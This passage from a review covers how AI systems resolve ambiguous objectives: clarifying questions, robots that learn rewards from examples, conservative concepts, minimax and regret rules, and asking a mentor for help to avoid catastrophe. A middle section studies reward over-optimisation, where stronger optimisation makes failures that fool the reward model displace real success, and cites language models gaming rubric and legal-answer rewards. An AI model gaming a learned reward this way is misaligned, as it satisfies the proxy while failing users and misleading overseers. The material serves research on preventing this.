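All these results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often deployed agents stop to ask, or whether they ask at the right moments. The users are also unusually helpful. In CIGAsk's training and main tests, GPT-4o plays a user who knows exactly what they want and says so when asked. People compared CLAIM's output with other models' and mostly preferred it to the smaller models' output, but the requests weren't their own.

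### When the right objective isn't on the list

The robot that had no feature for notebooks concluded that the person disliked company, because the path around the notebook also led away from the person. Questions don't necessarily correct this error. If the robot shows two paths across the same table, the person will again choose the one that avoids the notebook, and the robot will become more confident in its wrong conclusion. Merker and colleagues' method can't help either, because it picks which features need attention from a list someone has already supplied.

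Clarifying questions can partly make up for a language model's failure to consider the right reading, because the model can propose new candidates after every reply. If the right reading makes up 2 per cent of what the model would propose, 20 independent samples will miss it about two times in three. But if each truthful answer rules out half of the remaining wrong readings, the right one will make up about 14 per cent of proposals after three answers, and the chance that 20 new samples miss it will fall to about 5 per cent.

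This doesn't work for a reading the model would never generate. CLAIM's five models might all interpret "book the cheapest flight" as a request for the lowest fare, and their agreement would suggest that nothing is missing. CLAIM's separate check for missing information might catch the red-eye problem, but it relies on a language model that may share the assumption. An open question such as "Is there anything about this flight you would object to?" doesn't depend on the list of candidates, though the user has to think of red-eyes unprompted.

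Query systems have this problem too. SQuID, for example, couldn't describe the Russian films. But a database user can at least check the results for people who don't belong.

### When the principal has no ready answer

People sometimes give wrong answers, and a noise model such as the one in the table of mug questions can account for occasional mistakes. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave such errors out of their method and treat "I don't know" as noise. But that answer can be informative, because it may mean that the person is indifferent, that the options are too similar, or that the person has never thought about the matter. Each of these calls for a different next step.

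Systematic errors are harder to deal with than random ones. If the person never looks at the mug when comparing paths, the robot will infer that they don't care about it, and more questions will only reinforce that inference. Merker and colleagues address this with explanations that tell people where to look. When several people can answer, the system can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of learning from human judgments, describes methods that send each question to the person whose expertise should help most.

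A deeper problem is that the preference may not exist until someone asks about it. The example assumes that Alice would pay exactly $3 to avoid a red-eye, though she never thought to mention it. A real traveller might settle on a figure only when asked, and the figure might depend on how the question is worded. The experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods suggests that this can happen. Two sequences of questions could then lead the same person to different objectives, each consistent with every answer given in its sequence.

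The methods in this section assume a fixed objective that the answers reveal, so they can't detect when someone is making up their mind while answering. A system could check by asking again later, in different words or a different order, and treating the objective as unsettled if the answers change. Making up one's mind this way isn't always a fault. Someone who has just compared flights may have a more considered view of red-eyes than before, and may be glad of the question. The danger is that the system influences the view it is supposed to find out.

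Database users also decide things as they go, such as whether a roboticist with one paper on databases belongs on the list. For them, the undecided cases are usually specific rows, which they can look at one at a time and change later.

### When every answer would be the same

Potential shaping limits what a robot can learn from questions about behaviour. The two reward functions from the earlier example, with −5 and 0 or +4 and −10 for the route over the laptop, both make the detour the better route, so asking which route is better can't distinguish them. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions may explain the same behaviour, even when their questions have settled what the demonstrator would do in each state.

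In principle, a question about part of a route could distinguish the two functions. On the first step alone, the laptop route scores worse than the detour under the first function (−5 against −1) and better under the second (+4 against −1). But the person would have to judge that step without thinking about what comes next, which is an unnatural way to judge moving coffee over their laptop.

Changing the environment may be more natural. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the system can choose among environments where actions have different effects, and it requests each demonstration in the one that should be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Across the environments it can choose from, its error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations.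 In other environments, some error may remain however many it sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to clarifying questions, because answers are a kind of behaviour. A person who wants coffee spilled on the laptop and always says the opposite of what they want would give the same answers as an ordinary person. To learn anything from answers, a system has to assume that people roughly mean what they say, which is usually safer than assuming that they steer a robot arm well.

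For queries, the corresponding problem is much smaller, because the system can ask about an imaginary row and most users will know the answer.

### When a small difference splits the candidates best

Rules that pick the question that splits the candidates most evenly don't account for how much a wrong choice matters. Suppose a robot has 16 equally probable candidates for what the person with the coffee wants. The mug's handle should be on the left under eight of them and on the right under the other eight, and getting it wrong lowers the score by 0.1. Within each group of eight, the short route, which passes over the laptop, scores 1 higher than the detour under seven candidates and 100 lower under the eighth. Asking about the handle splits the candidates evenly, but the answer doesn't help the robot choose a route.

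Asking about the handle gains 1 bit of information, while asking about the laptop gains 0.54 bits. Without an answer about the handle, the robot has to guess, which has an expected loss of 0.05. Without an answer about the laptop, its best choice is to take the detour, which has an expected loss of about 0.88. The laptop question is therefore worth about 17 times as much, even though it provides less information.

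Cohn, Durfee and Singh choose questions by this kind of value in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*. For each possible answer, their system calculates how much better its new policy would be than its current one, then averages over the answers. They compared this method with the rule of Lopes and colleagues in a simulated grid of 441 squares, where the robot could ask up to five questions. When distant rewards counted for little, the Lopes rule did no better than random questions, because it selected questions about squares the robot would reach too late to matter. In one setting, the Lopes rule overtook their method after four questions, because the most valuable next question isn't always part of the best sequence.

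Bajgar and colleagues combine the two approaches. Under their rule, the robot seeks information about the regret of its current policy and ignores rewards that can no longer change a decision. Theirs is the first method with a guarantee that, after enough demonstrations from an imperfect demonstrator, the robot's policy will probably be close to the best one. Lazzati and Metelli propose a more cautious rule, which rates each possible source of feedback by how much it would help in the worst case.

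All these rules score how bad each outcome would be using the same candidate objectives that are in doubt. If no candidate heavily penalizes soaking a laptop, the rules give the robot no particular reason to ask about it. The language-model methods ignore the stakes. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method counts solutions, and CIGAsk gives the same reward of 0.3 for asking about any ambiguous request, whether it involves deleting files or choosing a font.

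Query systems that only count candidates also ignore the stakes, although they can often estimate them by running the remaining queries and comparing the results. A question that affects 500 rows usually matters more than one that affects two. But when a hospital uses a query to find patients who need a drug warning, a single missing row could be the most serious error.

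## Should a system act, ask or hold back while several readings remain?

Questions take time, so a system may have to act before it has asked enough. How careful it needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do. A QBE system shows its guess to the user. If SQuID wrongly adds the filter "male" to a search for funny actors, the user may notice that the list contains no women and can type another name. A robot acts on its guess by searching for the behaviour that its learned reward function scores highest. If the function gives high scores to some bad outcomes, this search tends to find them.

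Suppose there are 10,000 possible outcomes, and the user wants ten of them. A learned test accepts all ten, but it also accepts 1 per cent of the rest, or about 100. Used as a query, the test returns about 110 rows, and the user can see that most of them are wrong. A robot rewarded for any outcome that passes the test will end up with a wrong one about ten times out of 11 if all the accepted outcomes are equally easy to reach, and more often if the wrong ones are easier.

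### Goals learned from examples of success

Some robots learn from examples very similar to a QBE user's rows. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a person supplies states in which a task is already done, such as images of a block at its target, without showing how to get there. The obvious reward is the output of a classifier trained to tell these states from the ones a randomly acting robot reaches. However, the classifier's scores may be badly wrong for states that random actions never produced, and a robot learning to maximize this reward soon reaches such states.

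Their method, VICE, retrains the classifier as the robot learns, using the robot's latest states as negative examples. If the classifier mistakes a state for the goal, that state becomes a negative example in the next round. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. With the plain classifier, it finished an average of 2.7 metres from the goal in one version of the task and 3.9 metres in another. With VICE, it finished about 0.6 metres away in both.

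Like the closed-world assumption in QBE, treating every state the robot reaches as a failure can mislabel real successes. VICE allows for this by including the robot's action probabilities in the classifier's formula, so a state need not lose its reward just because the robot has learned to reach it. The method also needs many examples, 500 for the crawling task and 10,000 for an object-pushing task.

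*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaced most of these examples with questions. A real robot arm started with 80 images of success for each task. At regular intervals during training, it showed the user an image of a state it had reached and asked whether the task was done. It asked 25 to 75 questions per task, and training took 1.5 to 4 hours. The table shows how often each trained robot succeeded in ten trials.

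| Task | Plain classifier | Classifier with questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The robot asked about the state that the classifier rated most likely to be a success. Singh and colleagues had also tried asking about the states the robot was least sure of, but this worked poorly. If the classifier gives a state a 99 per cent chance of success, the answer provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so a rule based on information gain would almost never select it. But a robot heads for the states with the highest scores, so an error there does far more damage than an error about a borderline state.

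### What optimisation does to a flawed reward

Language models raise the same problem. Developers often train a reward model on people's judgments of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. It describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

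A formula used in *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on learned visual rewards, helps explain this. If training also penalises departures from the starting policy, the best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(k × learned reward)

where k is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a robot starts out succeeding 50 per cent of the time, for a learned reward of 1, and failing in an ordinary way 49 per cent of the time, for a reward of 0. In the other 1 per cent of attempts it fails in a way that fools the reward model, which gives it a score of 2.

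| Strength k | Real successes | Failures that fool the reward model | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 78% | 12% | 1.01 |
| 4 | 47% | 52% | 1.51 |
| 6 | 11% | 89% | 1.89 |

Mild optimisation mostly removes ordinary failures, so the robot improves. Stronger optimisation makes the rare failure more common until it replaces success. The learned reward rises throughout, so the decline can't be detected from it.

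Recent experiments with language models show similar patterns. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains models with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test examples. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only four. Its answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

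Not every error in a learned reward has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so this error does no harm when a system picks the highest-scoring answer. Errors matter when they favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, in a common kind of training, even errors that change which policies rank highest can be harmless or helpful. But developers usually need an independent measure of the true goal to tell which kind of error they have.

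One remedy is to collect new judgments during training, much as the robot arm did by asking questions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each new round helps less.

### One choice, several rules

A system that can't get more feedback has to choose an action while several objectives are still possible. Suppose the coffee robot has three equally likely objectives left, which put weights of −1, 0 and +1 on a level mug, and it can take one of two actions. Action A is a path that holds the mug very level, and is worth −1, 2 or 5 under those weights respectively. Action B is worth 1 whatever the weight.

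| Weight on a level mug | Value of A | Value of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A robot that maximizes average value chooses A, which averages 2 against 1 for B. One that maximizes worst-case value chooses B, because A could be worth −1. One that minimizes worst-case regret chooses A, because A is at most 2 worse than the better action, while B could be 4 worse.

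If the robot could first ask about the weight, it would choose B for −1 and A otherwise, for an average of (1 + 2 + 5) ÷ 3 = 8/3. A reliable answer therefore raises the average by 2/3 of a unit, so a robot that goes by averages should ask if the burden on the person is less than that. The best-worst-case rule gives the robot no reason to ask, even though it seems the most cautious. The worst case is 1 whether the robot picks B straight away or asks first, so even a slight burden on the person makes asking the worse option under this rule. An answer would reduce the worst-case regret from 2 to 0, so a robot that goes by regret has a strong reason to ask.

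The rules based on averages and regret can also disagree. Suppose A is worth −100 when the weight is −1, but the robot gives that weight a probability of 1 per cent and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A still has the higher average, at about 2.5 against 1, but its worst-case regret is now 101, so the regret rule switches to B. The average is the better guide if the 1 per cent is reliable. If it comes from an unchecked prior, the regret rule is safer because it doesn't use that figure.

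### What a minimax guarantee covers

Lazzati and Metelli write their rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss, as

x* = arg min over x of ( max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x) )

where L(r, x) is the loss from option x if r is the true reward. Rules of this form are called minimax rules. When the options are policies, the loss is regret, so the rule chooses A if the robot has to pick one of the two actions outright. A policy may also act at random, and the best one here takes A two thirds of the time. Its expected regret is then 4/3 whether the weight is −1 or +1, and less if it is 0.

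If the true reward is in the feasible set, the rule guarantees that the actual loss will not exceed the worst case over that set. The system can calculate this limit before it acts. Lazzati and Metelli call it the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. If the limit is higher than the principal can accept, the system needs more feedback, or the principal has to accept a weaker guarantee.

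In their experiment, a simulated driver had unknown preferences over three kinds of object on a road, and the system had to estimate how much the driver preferred always steering right to always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, this value could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the system couldn't tell which policy the driver preferred. The minimax estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be off by more than 0.82. The true value was 0.39. Most existing methods would use an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set, which could have been off by as much as 1.64.

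The guarantee depends on the limits the designer puts on rewards. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the same behaviour optimal but makes every regret ten times larger. Lazzati and Metelli keep rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, because without some limit the worst case could be infinite.

### Keeping to a narrow reading

A simpler kind of caution is to stay close to the examples. In QBE this means choosing a query at or near the specific boundary of the candidate set. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses a similar policy for AI systems, called "conservative concepts". In its example, a system has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept a very tiny screwdriver, which is cheaper to make. The system should instead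 make a fairly average one.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the idea with numbers. A user says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a set and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit:

- all odd numbers
- odd numbers from 3 to 19
- prime numbers from 3 to 19
- only 3, 5, 13 and 19.

The first rule is the simplest, but it also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are nothing like the examples. A conservative learner would choose the second or third.

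The size principle also favours the smaller sets, but it is a way of guessing what the user meant. A conservative learner may think the user meant all odd numbers and still offer 7 rather than 9⁹⁹⁹, because 7 is right under the first three rules.

Yudkowsky's other example is a system that has to make a safe burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. None of the ten is poisonous, so a simple rule learned from them wouldn't exclude poison. A designer could add a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might then use ricin, and after that a radioactive isotope. A narrow rule would exclude poisons the designer hadn't thought of, because the example burritos contained none. The rule has to apply to the burritos themselves, not just to how they look on camera, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

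The obvious objection is that a reading can be too narrow to be useful. The narrowest rule for the screwdrivers accepts only the 10,000 that the system has already seen, and the system can't copy any of them exactly. Even a goal that is only slightly too narrow can be a nuisance. In the robot-arm experiment, the book could go into any of several empty slots. According to Singh and colleagues, a robot whose goal was to match one image of success would always use the same slot, even when another was nearer.

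To set how narrowly a system should interpret its examples, a comment on the essay suggests penalising a wrongly accepted item 100 times as heavily as a wrongly rejected one. The system should then accept an item only if the probability that it belongs is above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and Taylor and colleagues note that neural networks are notoriously overconfident. Yudkowsky replies that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, so the system should keep to things very similar to the positive examples.

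A cautious system should be narrow about what it may do and broad about what it must avoid, so a narrow reading isn't always the cautious one. In the hospital search for patients who need a drug warning, the narrowest query misses the most patients. Similarly, a robot that has to avoid dangerous places needs a broad idea of "dangerous".

A conservative rule can also fail under strong optimisation. According to Arbital, even a simple and narrow concept may include a few dangerous cases, and a system that searches hard for the best option within it might find them. One suggestion is to flag any unusual step in a plan and have the user check it before the system acts.

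### Acting only where the candidates agree

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the unambiguously positive cases. A system that keeps a list of candidates can find these cases directly, because every candidate accepts them. It can act on those cases and ask about the rest. Taylor and colleagues use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for noticing cases that the examples don't settle.

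In an old story, a neural network was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but it learned to recognise the weather because all the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. A better system would have noticed that it had no picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* compares this with how a person might ask which distinction the user meant, or make new pictures that separate the possibilities.

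One version of the method is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner answers only when all its remaining candidates agree, and otherwise asks the user. If the candidates make definite predictions, each answer from the user eliminates at least one of them. A learner with the eight film queries would therefore ask at most seven questions and never put a wrong person in the results, if the right query is among the eight. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient methods of this kind exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. Some versions tolerate a set that lacks the right hypothesis, but they may need an exponential number of labels.

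Requiring strict agreement also leaves out how much an answer is worth. In the choice between A and B, the better action depends on which of the three objectives is right, so the robot would have to ask even if it would lose more by asking than the 2/3 of a unit it would gain from the answer.

### When the demonstrator is unpredictable

People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so a single action rarely rules out a model of a demonstrator for good. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, adapt the agreement rule to this case. Their system imitates the demonstrator and doesn't try to infer an objective, so it has no learned reward to exploit. It works as follows:

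1. It keeps a posterior probability for each model of the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the models and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total for that model and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator choose.

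Suppose one plausible model assigns probability 0.9 to the detour and 0.1 to the laptop route, while another assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The system takes the detour with probability 0.6 and the laptop route with probability 0.1, and hands over to the demonstrator with probability 0.3. If any plausible model assigns an action zero probability, the system won't take that action without the demonstrator.

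In a toy example, the system learned to choose restaurant features for a travel agency's three fussy clients. It had about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4 per cent of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues prove several guarantees, assuming that the true demonstrator is among the models, with a prior probability w. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/w. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and there are |A| possible actions, then on average

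sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The total is finite, so the system must ask less and less often. But if the models in the toy example all have equal priors, the right-hand side comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas the actual total can't average more than about 487. The formula therefore gives almost no indication of how soon the need for help fades.

A further theorem covers disasters. If an event is very unlikely when the demonstrator is in charge, it is also unlikely when the system is, provided that the surroundings respond the same way to both. This bound is weak too, since squaring the demonstrator's already tiny probability of causing the event divides the bound by only about eight. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in practice no model will match a person exactly, and that choosing α requires an estimate of w.

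### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A system can also ask because a situation is new, even if all its candidate readings agree about it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, and define a catastrophe as any harm that can't be repaired. Avoiding catastrophe requires a much stricter standard than good average performance. If the agent runs a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe at every step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is about 37 per cent.

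They first prove that an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each unrelated to the others. The agent asks too rarely to cover most sections, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

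The agent can avoid this under two main assumptions. One is that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the mentor's action for situation x′ is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent then follows such an algorithm most of the time. It asks for help when the mentor hasn't chosen the proposed action in any similar situation, and occasionally at random.

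With n numbers to describe each situation and T steps in total, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor: T^(−1/(2n + 1))

number of questions: T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2))

For n = 1 and a million steps, these come to 0.01 and 100,000. For n = 19, the number of values in the coffee robot's state, they come to about 0.7 and 840,000, so the agent might have to ask at about five of every six steps and still get almost no guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and a real robot might do much better, especially if only a few of the 19 values matter.

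*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. It describes an agent with two untried actions, one of which leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. Trial and error can't help, because the agent can't undo its first choice. Some earlier theories avoid the problem by judging an agent only on what it does after a mistake, so an agent permanently stuck with low reward counts as a success.

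Under similar assumptions, an agent that can ask a mentor has an average shortfall compared with the mentor that falls towards zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The shortfall can again fall very slowly when each situation takes many numbers to describe. With 19 numbers, halving the bound on the shortfall takes about a trillion times as many steps.

Asking about new situations covers some cases that asking about disagreements misses, such as the "30 cm" in a column of inches. Both methods fail on the notebook, because the coffee robot had no feature for it and so treated tables with and without a notebook as the same situation. The distance between the two is zero but the right action differs, which breaks the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions.

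Both results also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. This is reasonable for a robot that can put the mug down and wait. But a self-driving car at motorway speed may have no time to ask, and stopping in its lane could be more dangerous than acting on a sensible guess.
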